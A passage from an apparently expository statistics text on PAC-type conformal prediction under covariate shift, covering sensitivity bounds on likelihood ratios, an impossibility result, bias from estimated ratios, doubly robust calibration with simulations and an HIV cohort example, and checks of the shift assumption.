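Worst-case weighted quantiles had appeared earlier in causal inference. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, Jin, Ren and Candès (2021) wanted to predict how a patient would respond to a treatment, using data on people who had received it. Doctors may have chosen whom to treat for reasons missing from the records. Treated patients can then differ from other patients with the same recorded characteristics, so the covariate shift assumption fails.

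They allow the ratio to depend on the outcome y as well as on x, provided that it stays between two known functions of x:

w_lo(x) ≤ w(x, y) ≤ w_hi(x).

Knowing the unrecorded reasons may change the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ in either direction. Suppose half of all patients receive a drug, but only a quarter of a certain type do. If the type alone determined the chance of treatment, the likelihood ratio of all patients to treated patients would be 0.50/0.25 = 2 for this type. With Γ = 1.5, the true odds of treatment could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.50, rather than exactly one to three. The chance of treatment is then between 18.2% and 33.3%, and the likelihood ratio is between 1.5 and 2.75.

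Jin and colleagues give one procedure with marginal coverage and another with a PAC-type guarantee. If the analyst knows each patient's probability of treatment given the recorded characteristics, the second procedure reaches coverage of 1 − α with probability at least 1 − δ over the data. If the analyst has to estimate that probability, the coverage level falls by an error term that depends on the quality of the estimate. Jin and colleagues also prove that the PAC intervals are as narrow as possible for certain classes of prediction problems.

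They raise Γ until the prediction interval for the treatment effect includes zero, instead of committing to one value. In data on a programme meant to change students' mindsets, 7.2% of the students had a 90% interval that stayed above zero up to Γ = 2. For these students, unrecorded factors would have to change the odds of treatment by more than a factor of two to explain away the evidence of a benefit.

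PS-W can also handle ratios that depend on the label. Accepting examples with probability w(x, y)/B still produces draws from the target, and PS-W already takes the worst case over each example's ratio separately. The guarantee therefore holds whenever the intervals contain w(x, y), even if the distribution of labels given inputs has changed. Unlabelled data can only provide an interval for the ratio of the input distributions, so the user has to assume a limit on how much the label probabilities given the input have changed. If each of these probabilities may have changed by a factor of up to 1.2 in either direction, the interval from 1.76 to 2.27 widens to 1.47 to 2.72.

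## Likelihood ratios estimated from data

A certified interval for the likelihood ratio preserves the PAC guarantee, but few users have one. They usually treat a single estimate ŵ as the true ratio.

Researchers are still finding better ways to fit ŵ. KMM-CP (2026), for instance, uses kernel mean matching, which chooses weights for the source inputs so that their weighted averages match the target averages for a large family of functions at once. It also uses selective prediction, which restricts the method to inputs where source and target overlap enough for the weights to be reliable. However, its coverage guarantee is only marginal.

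### Why the user has to assume something about the shift

Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, proved that no method can give a useful finite-sample guarantee if the shift is entirely unknown. In their setting the user has labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. Inputs and labels are vectors of real numbers with a joint density. The method may use random numbers, and it must satisfy the PAC guarantee for every such distribution that meets the covariate-shift assumption and Q_X ≪ P_X. Then, for every one of these distributions and almost every label y,

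Pr( y ∈ C_D(X) ) ≥ 1 − α − δ,

where the probability is over the data and a new target input X. With α = δ = 5%, the set contains each label at least 90% of the time, however implausible the label is. If labels can be any real number, the expected length of the set is infinite. Qiu and colleagues state that a similar result holds for discrete labels.

Their proof uses marginal coverage and a theorem of Shah and Peters (2020) on testing conditional independence. A PAC set has marginal miscoverage of at most α + δ. Under covariate shift, the label is independent of whether the example comes from source or target, given the input. A test that rejects this independence when a new target label falls outside the set therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most α + δ. Shah and Peters showed that a test satisfying this bound for all continuous distributions has no power, so it rejects with probability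 at most α + δ even when independence fails. Suppose all target labels lie close to y. The method never sees target labels, so it builds the same sets as before, and these exclude y with probability at most α + δ.

A covariate shift can be undetectable in any finite sample. Suppose 5% of source patients are sick at every level of some blood measurement. Sickness may be random, with no shift. Alternatively, the measurement's far decimal places may determine who is sick. The range then divides into extremely narrow stripes, a random 5% of which contain only sick patients, and all target patients come from those stripes. The covariate shift assumption holds in this case too, with a likelihood ratio of 20 in those stripes and 0 elsewhere.

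If the stripes are so narrow that no two patients in the data share one, the two cases produce indistinguishable data. But 5% of target patients are sick in the first case and all of them in the second. A method valid in the second case must therefore almost always include "sick", and will also do so in the first.

Every usable guarantee assumes that such patterns don't occur. For interval-valued ratios, the smoothness constant E excludes them. A known bound B also avoids the impossibility result, because the α/B correction is valid for any ratio up to B. In the example, with B = 20 and α = 5%, the sets can miss at most 0.25% of source labels, so they would still have to include "sick" for most patients.

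### What a plugged-in ratio costs

Suppose the user fits ŵ on data separate from the calibration sample and rescales it to average one over the source. Then ŵ is the exact likelihood ratio for some distribution Q̂, whose inputs have density ŵ(x)p(x) and whose labels given the inputs are the same as in the source. Rejection sampling or the raised quantile, run with ŵ and its maximum, gives a PAC guarantee for Q̂. For the true target, the guarantee becomes

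Pr( L_Q(C_D) ≤ α + Δ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where Δ is the largest difference between the coverage under Q and under Q̂ at any threshold.

Pournaderi bounds this bias by half the mean absolute error of the ratio:

Δ ≤ ½ · E_P| w(X) − ŵ(X) |.

The factor ½ arises because w and ŵ have the same mean under the source distribution, so the positive and negative parts of w − ŵ have equal source averages. Replacing w with ŵ changes the weighted probability of any event by at most one of these averages, which is half the source average of |w − ŵ|. Lei and Candès (2021) showed that the same quantity bounds the loss of marginal coverage. Pournaderi's result applies to coverage conditional on the calibration sample and holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of that sample.

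This bound can be much larger than the actual bias. Suppose two groups of patients each make up half of the source, with true ratios of 1.2 and 0.8, and the estimate is 1 for both. Half the mean absolute error is 0.1, so the bound allows a bias of 10 percentage points. If the scores have the same distribution in both groups, the actual bias is zero, because reweighting the groups does not change the overall distribution of scores. If instead a threshold misses 9% of labels in the first group and 1% in the second, the true target miscoverage is 0.6 × 9% + 0.4 × 1% = 5.8%, while the estimated ratios imply 5%, a bias of 0.8 points.

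Pournaderi's sharper bound captures this effect:

Δ ≤ ½ · E_P| E_P[ w(X) − ŵ(X), given the score S ] |.

The inner average is over source examples with the same score, so overestimates and underestimates of the ratio among them cancel. Only errors correlated with the score contribute to the bias.

A user cannot determine Δ from the labelled source data, because the data have the same distribution whether the true target is Q or Q̂. A user who can justify an upper bound on Δ can subtract it from α, as with the bias from clipping. Otherwise, the guarantee holds at the unknown level α + Δ.

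### Bias and maximum in a simulation

Pournaderi measured the bias in his smooth-shift simulation, which has five input variables and a true maximum ratio of 4.07. He estimated the ratio by logistic regression, which had the correct form for this shift, and by dividing two kernel density estimates. The table shows results for α = 10%, δ = 5% and 2,000 calibration examples. The inflation, in percentage points, is calculated from Bernstein's inequality with the estimate's maximum in place of B.

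| Estimate | Inputs from each population | Largest estimated ratio | Total variation between Q and Q̂ | Bias Δ | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 250 | 6.2 | 0.058 | 0.003 | 5.5 |
| Logistic | 1,000 | 6.5 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 5.7 |
| Logistic | 4,000 | 4.5 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 4.5 |
| Kernel | 1,000 | 36 | 0.189 | 0.003 | 19.6 |

The total variation distance equals half the mean absolute error, so the simple bound allows a bias of 2 to 19 percentage points. The measured bias was at most half a percentage point. It did not fall as the logistic estimate improved, but the differences are about the smallest the simulation could detect.

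The raised quantile with a logistic estimate met the target for all 500 calibration samples, because the inflation was much larger than the bias. The kernel estimate had an equally small bias, since most of its error was unrelated to the scores. However, its maximum of 36 pushed the inflation above α, so the sets contained every label, which made the estimate useless for a PAC guarantee. Without inflation, both kinds of estimate missed the target for about half of the calibration samples, as the true ratio does.

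These results show that a ratio estimate can be poor overall and still give nearly correct coverage, but they do not show that this is typical. Errors in the estimated ratio may partly explain why weighted conformal prediction missed its target on several of Park and colleagues' image shifts.

### Estimating the chance of error as well

The user can reduce the bias by estimating a second function, the chance of error at each input:

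e_τ(x) = the probability that s(x, Y) exceeds τ, given X = x.

This chance is the same in source and target, so the user can estimate it from labelled source data. Averaging it over unlabelled target inputs then estimates the target miscoverage without any ratio. But if the estimate ê_τ is wrong, so is the average. Qiu and colleagues therefore add a correction from the labelled examples. With n_P source examples and n_Q target inputs, their one-step estimate is

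L̂(τ) = (1/n_Q) Σ_target ê_τ(X_j) + (1/n_P) Σ_source ŵ(X_i) · ( 1{S_i > τ} − ê_τ(X_i) ).

The correction is a weighted average of the amounts by which the actual errors differ from the predicted ones. If ŵ and ê_τ come from separate data, the expected value of L̂(τ) differs from the true miscoverage by

E_P[ ( ŵ(X) − w(X) ) · ( e_τ(X) − ê_τ(X) ) ].

The bias is thus an average of products of the two errors, and it vanishes if either estimate is exact. In the example with two groups, the true miscoverage is 5.8%, and the expected values are:

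| Estimated ratios | Estimated chances of error | Average over target inputs | Correction | L̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (wrong) | 9% and 1% (right) | 5.8% | 0 | 5.8% |
| 1.2 and 0.8 (right) | 5% and 5% (wrong) | 5.0% | +0.8 points | 5.8% |
| 1.1 and 0.9 (half wrong) | 7% and 3% (half wrong) | 5.4% | +0.2 points | 5.6% |
| 1 and 1 (wrong) | 5% and 5% (wrong) | 5.0% | 0 | 5.0% |

Halving both errors reduces the bias from 0.8 to 0.2 points. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust because it converges to the correct value if at least one of the two fitted functions converges to the true function.

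### From the estimate to a threshold

Qiu and colleagues turn this estimate into a method called PredSet-1Step:

1. Train the score on separate data and fix a grid of candidate thresholds.
2. Divide the remaining source examples and target inputs into folds, commonly five or ten.
3. For each fold, fit ŵ and ê_τ on the other folds. Fitting ŵ takes a classifier that separates source from target, and fitting ê_τ takes one that predicts which source scores exceed τ.
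4. Compute L̂(τ) on each fold and average over the folds.
5. Add a normal confidence margin, z times the standard error of L̂(τ), where z is 1.645 for δ = 5%.
6. Start at the largest threshold and move down for as long as the estimate plus its margin stays below α. Deploy the last threshold that passes.

The squared standard error in step 5 is the source variance of ŵ · (1{S > τ} − ê_τ) divided by the number of source examples, plus the target variance of ê_τ divided by the number of target inputs. The search in step 6 needs no correction for multiple thresholds, for the same reason that the sequence of weighted tests needs none.

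The margin is valid only if the bias is small compared with the standard error, which shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the total number of examples and inputs. The bias is small enough if the product of the typical errors of ŵ and ê_τ shrinks faster than n^(−1/2). For example, both errors can shrink slightly faster than n^(−1/4), or one can shrink very slowly if the other shrinks fast enough. Flexible machine learning methods can meet this condition much more easily than the n^(−1/2) rate that a plugged-in ratio would need on its own.

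If one of the two fitted functions converges to the wrong function, L̂(τ) is still consistent, but it is no longer approximately normal around the true value, except in special cases such as a known ratio. Without approximate normality, the margin is not valid and the PAC guarantee no longer holds.

Under these rates, and with a bounded ratio, the method is asymptotically PAC:

Pr( L_Q(C_D) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ − r_n,

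where r_n tends to zero. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the limit is for one fixed distribution that the fitting methods can learn. At any given sample size, there are still distributions on which the method fails more often than δ.

The proven rate for r_n is slow, typically n^(1/4) times the square root of the product of the two errors. If both errors shrink like n^(−1/3), r_n shrinks like n^(−1/12), and halving it would take 4,096 times as much data. Qiu and colleagues think the bound can probably be improved. As it stands, it is of little use for a particular sample size, and the evidence for moderate samples comes from experiments.

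### Simulations and HIV data

Qiu and colleagues simulated a classification problem with three labels and 20 input variables, at α = δ = 5%. They used 200 datasets per setting, each with between 500 and 4,000 observations, about half from each population. PredSet-1Step performed reasonably with 2,000 or more observations. Without the correction term, the actual confidence was still below 90% with 4,000 observations, as it was for a method that plugged the estimated ratio into a weighted average of the errors.

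They also combined rejection sampling with an estimated ratio and a similar correction. This method's confidence seemed to approach 95% as the sample grew, but it performed much worse than the others at 2,000 observations or fewer. Ignoring the shift gave worse results with more data, because the calibrated threshold converged to the right value for the source rather than the target. When there was no shift, PredSet-1Step did about as well as the exact binomial method once it had 2,000 observations.

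With 200 datasets, these simulations can detect large failures but not small departures from δ.

Qiu and colleagues' real-data example uses a cohort study in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, which followed people without HIV from 2004 to 2011. The task was to use variables such as age, sex, marital status, wealth and local HIV prevalence to predict who would become infected. The source population came from urban and rural communities. For the target population, they chose peri-urban communities where antiretroviral treatment coverage was below 15%, to make the shift severe. They trained the score on 10,967 source participants and calibrated with 1,418 participants from each population. They hid the target outcomes during calibration and used them afterwards to measure the prediction sets' coverage.

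| Method | Threshold on one minus the outcome's estimated probability | Coverage in the target | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredSet-1Step | 0.905 | 96.0% | 94.8–96.9% |
| Variant that keeps L̂ between 0 and 1 | 0.900 | 95.4% | 94.2–96.4% |
| Exact binomial method, ignoring the shift | 0.805 | 91.9% | 90.4–93.2% |

The uncorrected sets clearly fell short of the 95% target, while the data are consistent with both corrected versions meeting it. These results come from one calibration sample, so they cannot show how often the method would fail over repeated samples. Unlike the simulations, they do test whether the covariate-shift assumption holds well enough in real data for the correction to help.

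### A weaker guarantee with smaller sets

Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, use the same two fitted functions to estimate the threshold itself. They add no confidence margin, so their sets are generally smaller. As Qiu and colleagues write it, their PAC guarantee has the form

Pr( L_Q(C_D) ≤ α + ε_n ) ≥ 1 − δ,

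where ε_n is a random error that tends to zero in probability as n grows. The approximation is in the miscoverage level, whereas for PredSet-1Step it is in the confidence. Sets with this guarantee will rarely exceed α by much in large samples, but they may often exceed it by a little.

This statement is much weaker than it looks. When the likelihood ratio is known, the ordinary weighted quantile also satisfies it, because its miscoverage converges to α. Yet that miscoverage exceeds α for about half of all calibration samples. A user who would accept 10.3% miscoverage instead of 10% may prefer the smaller sets, but one who has promised at most 10% needs the margin that larger sets provide.

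### Fitting the ratio on the calibration inputs

Pournaderi's bias bound requires ŵ to come from data separate from the calibration sample, but users often fit it on all source inputs, including the calibration inputs. The later of his two papers shows that this reuse is harmless to first order. The weighted score distribution fluctuates relative to Q̂, the distribution that the estimate implies, as it would with the true ratio. The result requires the estimate to converge to the true ratio, which must belong to a fitted family that is not too complex, such as logistic models with bounded features.

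Fitting the ratio on the calibration inputs can make coverage less variable than using the true ratio. In the example with two groups, suppose that by chance 52% of the calibration sample comes from the first group instead of 50%. The true ratios of 1.2 and 0.8 then give that group 61.9% of the weight, although it makes up 60% of the target. The fitted ratio instead divides the target share by the observed 52%, so the group receives exactly 60% if the user knows the target share accurately.

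Whether there is a net gain therefore depends on the number of target inputs. Pournaderi simulated a normal shift with 2,000 calibration examples and an 80% coverage target. With the true ratio, the theoretical variance of coverage, multiplied by m, was 0.736. The table shows how estimating the ratio changed this value.

| Source inputs used for the fit | Target inputs | Predicted change | Measured change |
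|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration inputs | 8,000 | −0.019 | −0.020 |
| Calibration inputs | 2,000 | 0 | −0.002 |
| Calibration inputs | 500 | +0.075 | +0.078 |
| 2,000 separate inputs | 2,000 | +0.050 | +0.051 |

The effects are small here. In another simulation with a bounded ratio, the change in variance ranged from a 10% reduction, with 16 times as many target inputs as calibration examples, to a 69% increase, with a quarter as many target inputs as calibration examples.

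A bootstrap inflation has to account for these changes. If the user resamples the scores but keeps the fitted weights fixed, the bootstrap estimates the variance as if the ratio were known. In the bounded-ratio simulation, with a permitted failure rate of 10%, this shortcut gave predicted failure rates from 8% to 17%. Correcting this requires resampling the calibration examples and the unlabelled inputs, refitting the ratio in every resample and recomputing the weighted distribution. With refitting, the failure rate matched 10% within simulation error even at m = 500.

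An estimated ratio can beat the true one only because the standard weighted threshold does not make full use of the data. Pournaderi proves that, when the ratio is known, this threshold has the smallest possible large-sample variance exactly when w is uncorrelated with coverage in the target. When the ratio is unknown and the user has N unlabelled target inputs, the best achievable variance, multiplied by m, is

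E_P[ w² · e_τ(1 − e_τ) ] + (m/N) · (variance of e_τ over the target).

The one-step estimate reaches this limit under its rate conditions. In Example B, if the model always fails on the subgroup and N = m, the formula gives about 0.05, compared with 0.24 for the weighted quantile with the true ratio. But this gain requires using source labels to learn that the model fails on the subgroup, and a sample of 2,000 contains about one subgroup member.

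### Checking the covariate-shift assumption

A user with even a few target labels can test a consequence of the covariate-shift assumption. If the assumption holds and the ratio is correct, the weighted calibration scores and the unweighted target scores estimate the same distribution. The test statistic in Pournaderi's diagnostic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, multiplied by √(mn/(m + n)), where n is the number of target labels. The critical value comes from bootstrapping both samples.

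A rejection means that the distribution of labels given inputs has changed or that the ratio is wrong, but the test does not show which. Failing to reject does not confirm either assumption. The test cannot detect a change in the labels that leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. For example, if a model used to predict two units too high and now predicts two units too low, its absolute errors are the same. Such a change does not affect the overall coverage of sets built from absolute errors, but it would matter for a score that treats overprediction and underprediction differently.

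With few target labels, the test also has little power. For n = 100, the gap must exceed roughly 14 percentage points for the test to reject at the 5% level, even with an unlimited calibration sample. The test would usually fail to detect a fall in coverage from 90% to 80%.

A user who cares about one deployed set can check it more directly by counting its errors on the target labels. The exact binomial bound applies to this count without any assumption about the shift, as long as the user chose the set before seeing those labels. With 100 target labels, α = 10% and δ = 5%, a set that truly misses 5% of labels would pass this check only 44% of the time, so failing it is weak evidence that the set is bad.
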